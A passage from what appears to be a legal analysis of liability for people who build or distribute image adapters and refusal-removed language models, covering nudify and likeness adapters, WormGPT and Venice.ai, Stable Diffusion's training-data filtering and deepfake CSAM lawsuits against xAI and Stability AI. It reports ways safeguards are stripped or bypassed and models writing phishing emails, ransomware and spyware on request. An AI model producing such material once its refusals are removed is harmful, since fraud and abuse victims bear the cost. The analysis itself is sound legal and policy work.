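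Requiring consent for all likeness adapters would avoid the problem but suppress parody. A satirist who wants to show a prime minister asleep in a bank vault will not get permission, and should not need it. Consent is, however, a reasonable condition for nearly all sexual images. A few cases would remain difficult because naked caricatures of politicians are an old form of satire, but a photorealistic nude with no joke or comment in it would not be among them. The parody argument is also much weaker for an adapter that depicts somebody's classmate, whom the public has no reason to satirise.

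**Likeness adapters offered for sexual use** are easier to judge if the evidence shows such an offer. One "sexy" tag is weak evidence. Wagner and Cetinic suggest that uploaders add popular tags to make their models easier to find, and the tag might refer to an evening dress. The uploader who admitted training on explicit pictures provided much better evidence, because the statement is evidence of the adapter's design and lets users know what to expect. Under a statute worded like section 1201, either design or marketing would be enough.

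Consent remains the main defence, but it has to cover the specific use. A performer might sell an adapter of herself to subscribers, which would be lawful adult work. Her agreement to appear in a film does not give a stranger permission to generate unlimited new scenes with her face. Wang and colleagues describe a model of a social media creator. The model's maker said the training pictures came from the creator's own accounts, including a subscription site. Paying to see those pictures would not give the maker permission to build the model.

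**General nudity adapters** have substantial lawful uses. *World Simulator* (2026), about an art project on queer erotica, points out that commercial video generators block nudity and that developers appear to remove explicit material from the training data of open models too. It objects that companies promise models of the human world but leave sex out of them. An artist who wants to draw naked adults may therefore need an adapter. Some people who download it will use it for abuse, but its maker knows this only in the general way that the gun makers knew some of their guns reached cartels.

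A name or description can change that result. Wagner and Cetinic found that one of the 30 most downloaded adapters on Civitai had a name that referred to nudifying people. Such a name is evidence of marketing even if the file works the same way as an ordinary nudity adapter. A maker who only wanted to improve figure drawing could easily have chosen another name.

Comparing an adapter with its base model may be less decisive here. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the models they had found, covering sexual, violent and other restricted content, and had a separate AI model score the harmfulness of the pictures from 1 to 5. In the categories they were specialised for, the adapted models averaged 3.42 and the base models averaged 3.07. On average, the makers had strengthened an ability that the base models already had.

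Models built to remove clothing from photos of people fail the test because, like disguised microphones, they are most useful when the person pictured has not consented. Adults can lawfully use them on pictures of themselves, but a maker would have to show that this is more than a small part of the tool's use.

**Models built for CSAM** raise no question of consent, since a child cannot give it. Proof that a maker trained a model to produce realistic sexual images of children should be enough, without evidence about its advertising or users. But Wagner and Cetinic note that some anime images may count as protected artistic expression, although the same scene might be illegal in a photorealistic style. Some of the 1,105 models for depicting minors in sexual contexts may produce only drawings, so not all of them are necessarily illegal.

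### Adapters that are harmless until someone combines them

Sorting files into types works only if people use them one at a time, but people often combine them. Suppose Ana publishes an adapter of a well-known singer and asks people not to make sexual images with it, and Ben publishes a nudity adapter for life drawing. A stranger loads both, so each layer uses W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ instead of the original weights W. The stranger can then make fake nudes of the singer, even though neither file contains both the singer and nudity.

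*LoRAShield* (2025) treats this as an attack on someone in Ana's position. Even if she had altered her adapter to resist sexual use, a second adapter could undo that change. Screening uploads would not prevent this. Suriyakumar and colleagues stress that what an adapter can do depends on how people use it, and their test checks only for direct training on prohibited material, so it would give a host no reason to flag Ana's file. A host might flag Ben's as adult material, but that would not make it abusive.

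Which adapters the stranger needs also depends on the base model. Cui and colleagues cite research showing that Stable Diffusion models can produce sexual images from simple prompts but are less good at depicting particular people. With such a model, the stranger needs only Ana's adapter, but if the base model cannot draw nudity, the stranger needs Ben's as well. Ana may have chosen her base model simply because it is popular, so her choice is weak evidence of her purpose.

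In this example, the stranger made the abusive tool. Ana and Ben each supplied one part to the public and had no connection with each other or with the abuse. This would still be true if they knew in general that people combine adapters.

But if Carla merges the two adapters into a model and publishes it, she has supplied other people with a tool for making nudes of the singer, and a court can judge that file on its own. The same is true if she builds a website that loads both adapters, much as Wullems did with other people's add-ons.

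Carla could also encourage abuse without distributing a model. Cui and colleagues found links on the forum to two guides. One was about making sexual fakes and told readers where to find adapters of particular celebrities, so its writer was recommending a combination for abuse. The other was a general tutorial for a video model. People could use it to make nude videos, but its writer was teaching them to use ordinary software.

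Ana would lose her defence if she did something similar, such as writing that her adapter "pairs well" with Ben's or illustrating her page with pictures made using both. Either would show that she was offering the combination, whatever she had asked of users.

If one person publishes both halves of an abusive tool as separate files, or two people agree to publish one half each, a court should treat the halves as a single product, because neither half was added by a stranger. Otherwise, people could escape liability by dividing the tool into two innocent-looking files.

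But if Ana and Ben really are strangers, no supplier is responsible for the combined tool, and the singer's claim is against the person who used it, whom she may never identify. The law could reduce this gap by placing duties on services that run adapters on their own servers. Such a service receives the request to load Ana's and Ben's files together and can refuse it.

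## Language models with their refusals removed

An undressing adapter gives an image model one narrow ability. Removing a language model's refusals has a much broader effect, because the model keeps nearly all its skills but stops declining requests. It will help a fraudster write a convincing fake message from a bank, or help the bank's security team write the same message to test its staff.

Training a model to be better at fraud would be different from removing its refusals, because it adds a harmful skill. The training data can help show which of the two a maker intended. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 637 models without safeguards whose makers listed their training data. The makers of 183 used data with the refusals taken out, which suggests that they only wanted a more compliant model. The makers of the other 454 used data with harmful content,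 ranging from racist text to sexual role-play. This is weaker evidence of a harmful purpose than it sounds, because a small amount of such data can also stop a model refusing.

### Three counts of refusal-removed models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using keywords in several languages, and also checked the accounts of 15 prolific makers. The firm then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 rejected 30% as irrelevant and classed 3,471 of the rest as original refusal-removed models and 8,164 as repackaged copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original. No person checked the sorting, and the firm did not measure GPT-5's error rate, so these totals are approximate.

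At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, and three redistributors made 52% of the copies. The largest takes public requests, and about 80% of its output is models with their refusals removed. It must know that many people want such models, but it may not know how they use them.

Making these models has also become easier. After an automated tool came out in November 2025, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. As the work gets quicker, the fact that someone made such a model is weaker evidence of how determined they were or why they wanted it.

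Two earlier studies of Hugging Face produced different totals, mainly because they counted different things. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted originals and copies together and found 8,608 model pages by September 2025. The search also covered models labelled for role-play, whose makers may not have removed any refusals. Together, the models had 43 million downloads, compared with 38 million for one popular, unaltered Alibaba model. Download counts can also include many downloads by the same person.

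Lin and colleagues found 11,598 models by tracing family relationships. Their software flagged a model as probably lacking safeguards if it descended from one without them or if its maker had trained it on data known to be harmful. About three-quarters of the models were compressed copies. The list also includes models that never had refusals, such as an early Mistral AI model with almost 20 million downloads. Those downloads are not evidence of demand for refusal removal.

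| Study | Models found | Compliance with harmful requests, altered v. ordinary models | Applications classed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | Not tested | 411 of 1,643 (25%) |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608, originals and copies together | 80.0% v. 19.2% | Not studied |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598, including some that never had refusals | 69.3% v. 23.1% | 14 of 229 (6%) |

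### What the compliance tests measured

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones. (10a Labs quotes 74.1%, from an earlier draft.) Compliance rose most for requests for harmful instructions, including scripts for phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or paying money), from almost zero to more than 75%. GPT-5 graded the responses here too, but Sokhansanj checked 300 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 99.7% of them on whether a model had complied.

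Lin and colleagues tested 84 models without safeguards and 22 with them, using 55 requests. They counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases, so a useless answer could count as compliant. The models without safeguards complied with 89% of the requests about malware but only 40% of those for adult content.

Both studies leave little doubt that the alterations work, but their tests define "harmful" broadly. Some of Sokhansanj's requests concern Chinese rules on political speech, and a person in Paris or Chicago could lawfully make them. Lin and colleagues include political campaigning and personal financial advice, which people lawfully produce every day, though AI companies' policies may restrict them. A high compliance rate therefore shows that a model ignores the rules its developer trained into it, only some of which match the criminal law.

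### What people build with them

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use refusal-removed models, recommend them or offer them by default. General chatbots make up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each. The firm classed 411 applications as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. It reported no harmless category, so a program that summarises invoices could at best be classed as ambiguous. Its definition of malicious covers hacking, fraud, malware and content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which might include lawful erotic fiction. An AI classifier made these judgments too, again without a human check.

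Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read the code and descriptions of GitHub projects. The reviewers agreed that 229 applications used models without safeguards, and they judged most benign and 14 malicious. Eleven of the 14 were for adult role-play and three for adult storytelling. One of the 14 imitates Hitler and produces hateful text, so these labels cover more than erotica. The reviewers found no application in this sample designed for fraud or malware.

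10a Labs searched later and more widely, and found nine dedicated malware generators. It also found 257 cybersecurity tools, many of which could be used for attack or defense. Neither the 25% nor the 6% figure is a crime rate, and the gap between them could reflect a real change, different definitions or classifier mistakes. Nobody has done the human review needed to explain the gap.

Lin and colleagues also looked in places where abuse was more likely. They identified 52 websites running these models, of which 37 offered adult role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. But they had searched directories of AI services for those advertising a lack of restrictions, so the sample was bound to contain few ordinary businesses. They also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Twenty promoted applications, and 12 gave instructions for building one at home. These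 counts exclude people who run a model privately.

### WormGPT and its successors

Some sellers openly seek customers who want to commit crimes. WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, was a chatbot advertised for writing malicious software without the restrictions of ChatGPT. According to Lin and colleagues, it was reportedly built on GPT-J, a general-purpose open-weight model that its developers had released without refusals. GPT-J had been downloaded nearly six million times by 2025. Unlike WormGPT's customers, almost none of the people who downloaded GPT-J can have been seeking a tool for crime.

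Access to WormGPT cost from €60 a month to €5,000 for a private installation, according to Enterprise Security Tech. In August 2023, Krebs on Security (2023) reported that its maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, had begun adding restrictions because customers were trying to create ransomware and phishing scams. The programmer had advertised the service as free of such restrictions. It closed the same month, after Krebs had named the programmer.

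Other people then took over the WormGPT name. Enterprise Security Tech describes two later versions found by threat researchers at the security company Cato Networks. One ran on Grok, xAI's closed model, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. So a criminal service does not need weights with refusals removed, and a ban on those weights would not have stopped the version that used Grok. In a 2026 study, 10a Labs also found a WormGPT clone among the projects using Venice.ai's model or paid interface. Calling a new product WormGPT is a kind of advertising, much like StreamCast's promotion to former Napster users, because it implies that customers can do what they did with the old service.

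Another service, Xanthorox, is harder to judge. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* reports that Xanthorox's author announced it in October 2024 and began advertising it openly on darknet forums in February 2025. The chatbot can supposedly write malware and create phishing campaigns, yet the author publicly forbids these uses and threatens to ban customers for them. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* says anyone can subscribe. If the author never banned anyone, the prohibition would be no more persuasive than Grokster's emailed warnings, but actual bans would be much better evidence that the prohibition is sincere.

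Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site, calls these underground tools technically mediocre, but warns that they let inexperienced criminals attempt attacks that used to require skill. A tool's quality affects how much harm it does, but matters little to whether selling it is inducement. Someone who sells a clumsy phishing tool to fraudsters has still encouraged fraud if a customer goes on to commit it.

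Evidence about the scale of criminal use in 2026 is weaker than the headlines suggest. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of research by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. It describes criminals exploiting thousands of open models for scams, phishing and other abuse, and attributes this to both missing safety features and poor security. Poor security is a separate problem, because a criminal who hijacks a badly protected server is using a model that its owner may have installed for ordinary work, and the model's publisher did not encourage the break-in.

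In April 2026 a counterterrorism research centre hosted a demonstration of refusal-removed models for members of the US House of Representatives. Afterwards Representative Andy Ogles said that such software was available on "kind of the black market". WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, pointed out that people can download the models from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. The distinction matters in law because the place where someone offers a product is evidence of the customers they want. A listing on a fraud forum suggests a different purpose from a page on a site that millions of developers use.

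### Why lawful users want fewer refusals

Security testing is the clearest lawful use of these models. A company may hire testers to attack its network or send fake phishing messages to its staff. The testers need the same text and code that a criminal would, and only the client's permission makes their work lawful. A model cannot reliably tell whether a user has that permission, so a cautious developer may train it to refuse both the tester and the criminal.

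Researchers who build filters for hate speech or scams need realistic examples to train them on, and a model that refuses to write any is of little help. Novelists have a similar problem when a model refuses to write murderers, racists or sex scenes. Lin and colleagues list medical advice and anatomy among the "malicious" functions of the models they found, though patients and students have good reason to ask about both. The makers of 390 models mentioned such topics in their descriptions.

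Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that a startup in Palo Alto promises AI that "doesn't say no". Its latest product is an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The startup's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers the service to security testers, content moderation teams, researchers and defence contractors. The startup also sells controls that let a business set its own rules and keep an audit log, under the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." These controls are better evidence of a lawful market than the list of customers, which anyone could write, because a fraudster has no use for an audit log.

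If professionals can get what they need from a controlled service that keeps records, their needs do not fully explain why anyone should be able to download the same refusal-removed model anonymously. But a hospital may be unable to send patients' details to an outside company, and a journalist may not want to send a source's documents to one. For them, a downloaded model that works offline is safer.

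Another lawful reason to remove a model's refusals is to undo political censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Lin and colleagues count R1 1776 among their models without safeguards, and it has the second-highest number of "likes" on their list. But retraining a model to answer questions about Taiwan does not necessarily make it more likely to write ransomware, so inclusion on the list does not show that a model is a tool for crime.

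Perplexity's example also limits how far other makers can rely on the same justification, because it shows that a maker can try to remove one kind of restriction without advertising the removal of all the others. A maker who claims to be fighting political censorship but advertises that its model will write malware has explained only part of what it did.

### What "uncensored" means at Venice.ai

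Venice.ai commissioned the altered Mistral AI model described at the beginning. Erik Voorhees, who also founded the cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift, launched the service in May 2024. Axios (2024) described the launch as part of a wider dispute between supporters of free expression and supporters of safe expression. Venice says it does not store users' questions or censor the answers.

The company and its partners use "uncensored" in several senses. For its chief operating officer, the word is partly political. Devcon's description of her conference talk, *The Future of AI* (2024), promises AI that is "impervious to political fancy and ideology". The makers of the commissioned model use the word more technically. In a description that the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, they say they wanted to create the "most uncensored version" of Mistral AI's model. They also object that large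 AI companies change their models without warning and break their business customers' software, a complaint unrelated to crime or refusals. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, repeats a claim that the model is good at creative writing, role-play and philosophical discussion.

"Uncensored" can also be just the name of a product range. 10a Labs counted 144 models for sale on Venice, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A competitor, *Uncensored AI Chat*, divides its 128 models into uncensored, open and mainstream, and puts 15 in the least restricted group. Customers can switch between them depending on how restricted they want the model to be.

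The most specific advertising gives refusal rates. OpenRouter (2025), a company that sells access to many firms' models, announced that the commissioned model refused 2.2% of requests, compared with 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. Because these figures are measurements, they look more like a technical specification than an invitation, but what they advertise depends on the requests tested. Claude refuses far fewer than 71% of ordinary requests, so the test must have consisted largely of things that mainstream companies restrict. OpenRouter's announcement did not say what they were. The low figure advertises artistic and political freedom if the requests were mostly for explicit stories and blunt political opinions, but help with fraud if they were mostly for phishing messages. A claimant would want to see the questions and find out whether Venice expected its customers to know them.

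In *Unleashed AI*, Sophia Taylor of Certo reports that in tests Venice wrote a phishing email, ransomware and most of an Android spyware app on request. When asked for a program to record keystrokes, it also offered advice on making the program "stealthier". Before writing the spyware, the model generated reasoning that described the request as unethical and cited an instruction to answer "even if it's offensive or harmful". Certo sells software for detecting malicious phone apps, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

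If Venice wrote that instruction, it went beyond offering an unaltered model by telling the model to override whatever caution remained. This is good evidence that Venice wanted the model to comply with requests, but weaker evidence that Venice wanted it to produce spyware, because the same instruction would also lead it to write a violent short story. A court probably would not treat a model's reasoning about a request as knowledge held by Venice's managers, who never saw the request.

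Taylor also found users of hacking forums recommending Venice to one another because it was private and uncensored. Their posts show that the word "uncensored" appealed to some criminals. But Taylor does not report that Venice paid for or repeated the posts, so under the Hikma standard the posts do not show that the company encouraged wrongdoing.

Voorhees's statements are more revealing, though they suggest indifference rather than encouragement. According to Dataconomy, he said of users' searches at the launch that "we don't really care" and that Venice was not trying to "solve any individual user's morality". In an interview with Chris (2025), he argued that speech between a person and a machine "cannot be unethical, because there is no victim". That argument is reasonable for a private conversation, but a phishing message is written to be sent to someone else, who may lose their savings.

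Such indifference might support a claim of wilful blindness if Venice believed that a particular customer was probably committing fraud and avoided finding out. Declining to store anybody's conversations is different, because many lawful customers want privacy.

On this evidence, "uncensored" describes a model with fewer refusals, and the word has too many lawful meanings to be an invitation to break the law by itself. A seller can rule out those meanings, however, by putting the word next to an offer of ransomware or using it in a forum where everybody understands it to mean help with fraud.

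### One file offered in different ways

Suppose a programmer removes the refusals from a language model and publishes it with the description "Uncensored. Answers questions about medicine, security and sex without a lecture." A second person copies the file to a fraud forum and writes, "Uncensored. Writes bank messages your victims will believe." The weights are identical, but the second person is plainly encouraging fraud, while the programmer isn't encouraging any wrongdoing.

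This can happen because a model is still general-purpose after its refusals are removed. An investigator can learn a lot about an undressing adapter's likely use from what it adds to the base model. A refusal-removed model has too many possible uses for this to work. Inspecting the weights would show that somebody had made the model more compliant, but not whether they intended it for novelists or fraudsters. The evidence of purpose has to come from what people wrote, where they offered the file and what they built around it.

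10a Labs found the same pattern in the malware generators and other security tools it examined. Their makers had added instructions, connections to other software and an interface to existing models rather than training new criminal ones. Such an application can be tailored to abuse even though its model is not, as with a website whose only button is labelled "undress".

The programmer and the person on the forum are each responsible only for their own statements. A redistributor who automatically compresses the programmer's model and keeps the original description has only repeated an innocent statement.

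The WormGPT clone in 10a Labs' data used either the downloaded Venice model or Venice's paid interface, and which one it used could decide Venice's legal position. Venice has no ongoing connection with someone who downloaded the weights, but it can close a paying customer's account. If Venice learned that an account belonged to a fraud service and its staff then helped the service get better results, it would be acting like the pharmacy in Direct Sales, whatever it meant by "uncensored".

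## Training data and safeguard choices by the original developer

The makers of WormGPT and of Venice.ai's model started with weights trained by other organisations, which had already decided what to train on, what to test before release and which safeguards to keep. A developer can make these decisions carelessly without encouraging misuse, and people harmed through its model then have to rely on claims in negligence or product liability. The best evidence of how much these decisions matter comes from Stability AI, which filtered sexual images out of its training data and later appears to have stopped.

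### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion models between August and October 2022. It had trained them on LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web that included pornography and, as a researcher showed in December 2023, CSAM. The company trained Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, on part of the same collection after running a filter to remove adult content. Users complained, and one wrote on Reddit that people had abandoned the new version because it could not make sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues, whose study first appeared in December 2025, infer that Stability AI had resumed training on sexual images by the time it released SDXL in July 2023.

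They counted the derivatives of each generation on Civitai that were tagged for sexual content, and gave the ratio of these to other derivatives. The last column shows the approximate number of other derivatives, which is the count divided by the ratio.

| Generation | Sexual images in the training data | Sexually tagged derivatives | Ratio to other derivatives | Other derivatives (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
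| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | Apparently unfiltered again | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 |

Posted images follow the same pattern. Three searches for sexual images on Civitai returned at least 179,345 results for the first generation, 128 for the second and at least 300,000 for SDXL.

Filtering looks more effective when measured by counts than by ratios. Between the first and second generations, the number of sexual derivatives fell about 200-fold, but the ratio of sexual to ordinary derivatives fell by only about 60%. The count dropped mostly because people built very little of any kind on version 2. If version 2 had attracted as many ordinary derivatives as version 1 and kept its own ratio of 0.20, it would have had about 15,000 sexual derivatives rather than 186.

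The filter itself may have made version 2 unpopular, since people who wanted sexual images would have used other models for their other projects too. But users also complained that version 2 was poor at drawing celebrities and imitating artists. Version 1 was only three months old, was still free to use and already had plenty of software that other people had written for it. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the models' architecture and the community's tastes may explain part of the difference.

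It is unclear whether SDXL strengthens the case for filtering. Sexual use rose again after Stability AI had apparently dropped the filter, but SDXL's technical report does not describe how the company handled sexual images. The belief that it dropped the filter therefore rests partly on the rise in sexual use that dropping it is supposed to explain. Only the company's training records could show whether it did.

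The tags also cover lawful adult art, so none of these figures is a count of abusive models. They support the narrower conclusion that a developer who filters sexual images makes its model much less attractive to people who want to produce such images. They do not measure how much abuse the filter prevented, because anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1.

### Which safeguards survive a download

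A safeguard lasts after release only if the developer has built it into the weights. The table lists the main safeguards alongside what Kamachee and colleagues found in the technical reports and licences of ten popular families of open-weight video models. They chose general-purpose families on Hugging Face with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025.

| Safeguard | What happens to it after download | Video model families (of ten) with any disclosure |
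|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual images from the training data | It stays, but a fine-tuner can teach the model what it lacks | 2 |
| Training the model to suppress an ability, or to resist tampering | It stays, but further fine-tuning can usually undo it | 0 |
| Testing for sexual content before release | The results can change the release, but not copies already downloaded | 2 |
| Staged release, starting with a restricted service | The restrictions end when the developer publishes the weights | 0 |
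| A licence term against NCII | The words remain, but the developer can rarely enforce them | 5 |
| A separate filter on prompts or images | A user can switch it off | Not counted |

The most common measure is a licence term, which does the least to stop a determined user. No developer reported fine-tuning a video model for abuse and then testing it, as OpenAI had done with its language model. Only the developers of CogVideoX replied to the researchers' questions, and their short email is the source of one of the two disclosures in each of the filtering and testing rows. The other developers may have taken measures they did not disclose, and the researchers read only English-language reports, although several of the developers are based outside English-speaking countries.

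Filtering the training data creates a real obstacle because a fine-tuner then has to collect examples and teach the model an ability it never had. Suppressing an ability the model has already learned is usually a weaker safeguard, since the ability may still be recoverable from the weights. Researchers are improving suppression, however. Kamachee and colleagues cite a method for image models that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images while still letting the model learn from harmless ones.

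Both kinds of protection have a weakness that laboratory tests can miss. Once one skilled person defeats the safeguard, everyone else can download the result. A filter still delays that first person and may make the resulting tool worse. Stable Diffusion 2.x had only 186 sexual derivatives, which suggests that few people tried to restore what a filter had removed when an unfiltered model was available. More might have tried if every good model had been filtered.

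### A few video models dominate

Kamachee and colleagues also examined which of the ten video model families people used for sexual content. They compared search results on three ordinary and three sexual Reddit forums, and on Civitai and a site that archives its models. Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for 86% of the results on the sexual forums, but only 40% on the ordinary ones. On Civitai and the archive, Wan accounted for 62% of sexual video models and 41% of other video models.

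The paper lists four model families as disproportionately used for sexual content, including HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as well as those two. Of the four, only Wan has a larger share of sexual content than of ordinary content on all three of the paper's measures. LTX-Video's share of sexual models on Civitai was more than twice its share of ordinary ones, but its share of sexual results on Reddit was one twenty-fifth of its share of ordinary results. Even Wan's shares are nearly equal among videos posted on Civitai, where it was used to make 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the rest. Much of its dominance in sexual content therefore reflects its general popularity.

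A developer's disclosures also don't reliably predict what people do with its model. Alibaba reported, in one sentence without details, that it filtered all of Wan's training data for inappropriate content, yet Wan became the leading model for sexual video. Genmo disclosed none of the measures in the table for its Mochi 1 model, which accounted for about 14% of the ordinary video models on Civitai and under 1% of the sexual ones. A court would need more than the length of a technical report to decide whether a model was safe or carelessly made. It would need to know what the filter removed, how well the model could produce sexual images before anyone altered it, and how easily a fine-tuner could add that ability.

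### The class action against xAI and Stability AI

On 16 March 2026 three Tennessee teenagers, suing as Jane Does, brought a proposed class action against xAI in a federal court in California. They said that people had used its technology to turn real pictures of them into CSAM. The original complaint made 13 claims:

- producing, distributing and possessing CSAM, under a federal statute known as Masha's Law that lets victims sue (three claims)
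- benefiting from a sex-trafficking venture
- using the plaintiffs' likenesses without permission, and unfair competition, under Californian statutes
- defective design, argued once as strict liability and once as negligence
- carelessly carrying out a protective task the company had taken on, and negligence through breaking a statute
- negligent and intentional infliction of emotional distress
- public nuisance

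The plaintiffs amended the complaint on 14 July. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that two people joined the case, one from Wyoming and one from Wisconsin, and that the original three plaintiffs added Stability AI as a defendant to their claims. The plaintiffs allege in the new complaint that the app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". According to their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, the suit now covers two proposed nationwide classes, one for each company, with matching groups for Tennessee. The classes consist of people whose real images as minors were used to make sexually explicit content through Grok or apps built on Stability AI's models. The plaintiffs want damages, punitive damages and an order requiring better safeguards.

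The case against xAI concerns a service the company ran itself. Jane Doe 4 alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her taken when she was about 11, and that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than its competitors. She says xAI sent one report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives such reports in the United States, but left out the generated images and his internet address. The complaint says investigators asked for more and got no answer. Jane Doe 5 alleges that an adult relative of a classmate used Grok on a photograph from her eighth-grade graduation, when she was 14.

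Stability AI had no comparable view of what users did, so the claims against it focus on what it released. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the main allegations are that the company released Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing that its training data contained CSAM, and that it introduced stronger protections in version 2.0 but rolled them back because users found them prudish. Annika Martin, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public that the company "knew exactly how to rein this behavior in" and chose not to, for profit.

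Stability AI replied that it was "categorically wrong" to suggest that safety was not a top priority, and that it had "implemented robust safeguards". xAI, which renamed itself SpaceXAI in July, did not respond to NPR or CyberScoop. A week after the amendment, Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reported that the company had sued a Grok user. Suing a user puts the blame on the person who typed the prompt, but it would not clear xAI, because more than one party can be liable for the same image.

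Researchers published evidence of CSAM in LAION-5B in December 2023, 16 months after Stable Diffusion 1.0 came out. To prove that Stability AI knew in August 2022 that its training data contained CSAM, the plaintiffs will need other evidence, such as internal messages. It would be easier to show that the company knew the data contained a lot of pornography.

The plaintiffs must also connect Stability AI's choices to their own injuries. The original complaint blamed xAI alone for the abuse of the first three plaintiffs, and accused it of licensing its technology to outside apps. An app can use several models, so the plaintiffs will have to show which model made which pictures. The alleged rollback may have contributed to the abuse if the app ran on SDXL or a later model. It cannot have done so if the app ran on a first-generation model, which came before the rollback, and the claim would then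 depend on what Stability AI did in 2022.

### Other suits against xAI

Four other people are suing xAI alone in the same federal district, mostly over images that Grok posted publicly on X. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that this case, too, includes claims of negligence, defective design and public nuisance. A ruling on those claims could influence the case against Stability AI, though X users agree to terms of service and people who download a model may not. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI relied on X's terms of service when it asked to move the case to Texas.

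The main rulings in that suit have been procedural and have not decided whether an image generator can be a defective product. On 30 July the judge let the plaintiffs keep their names secret (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). He later refused to pause or transfer the case (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, in which the plaintiff accuses xAI of training Grok on the abusive images it had generated.

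### Carelessness, defective design and inducement

Unlike inducement, negligence does not depend on what the supplier wanted, so a developer that hoped nobody would misuse its model can still be liable. But the claimant must prove that the developer's lack of care caused the injury.

Strict liability for a defective design depends on the product rather than the company's conduct. Under California law, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. For the second test, a jury considers how serious and likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, and how much that design would have added to the product's cost or reduced its usefulness. Injured bystanders can sue as well as customers, which matters here because the person shown in a generated image has usually never used the model.

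Stable Diffusion 2.0 is unusually good evidence for both sides of that test. The plaintiffs can point to it as a safer design that Stability AI actually built and released. The company can answer that users rejected it, and that a filter strict enough to remove pornography may also discard harmless pictures of people and make the model worse at drawing anybody. The jury would then have to decide how much of the lost usefulness was lawful. It should count complaints from portrait artists against the filter and disregard those from people who wanted to make fake nudes of their classmates.

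The original complaint's list of "industry-standard" protections is less useful against Stability AI, because the plaintiffs wrote it for a company that runs its own service. Six of the 11 measures require access to what users are doing or control of the running system: filtering prompts, giving the model standing instructions, checking its output, comparing images with known CSAM, reporting offences and removing images on request. A developer that publishes weights cannot do these things for copies on other people's computers. It can filter its training data and test the model before release, so those steps are a fairer basis for judging whether it took reasonable care.

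The complaint also asserts that a model able to make sexual images of adults "cannot be prevented" from making CSAM. If a court accepted this without qualification, every open-weight model that can generate nudity might count as defective, including one that an artist uses for life drawing. Kamachee and colleagues describe the same technical difficulty but draw a narrower conclusion, criticising developers who train a photorealistic video model without effective filtering, fail to add adequate safeguards afterwards and publish the weights.

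A developer cannot defend itself merely by showing that its competitors do equally little. In 1932 an American appeals court considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio to receive weather warnings, and few other tugs carried one. The court held the owners liable anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Few safeguards have been disclosed for video models, but that would not excuse a developer for omitting an effective one that was cheap and well known.

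Negligence and design claims also face obstacles. Strict liability developed around physical goods, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. Manufacturers are often not liable for a danger that someone else created by substantially altering the product. That defence is strong if a fine-tuner taught a filtered model to make sexual images, but weak if the original model already made them well. A court may also treat the perpetrator's crime as the legal cause of the injury, unless that kind of crime was one of the dangers that made the release careless.

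Whether misuse was foreseeable depends on when the developer released the model. When Stable Diffusion 1.0 came out, people mostly used image models to make fakes of celebrities. A month later, researchers released a method for teaching a model one person's face from three to five pictures, which made it much easier to target private people. A developer releasing a similar model in 2025 would have known far more about misuse. NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, though these also covered material such as grooming guides.

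Public nuisance addresses harm to the community as a whole, and Martin has called AI-generated CSAM "a scourge on society". A public nuisance claim suits plaintiffs who want a court to change how a company behaves. An order against xAI could make it change Grok for every user. An order against Stability AI could affect future models and its own download pages, but not the copies people have already saved.

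### When a rollback is evidence of intent

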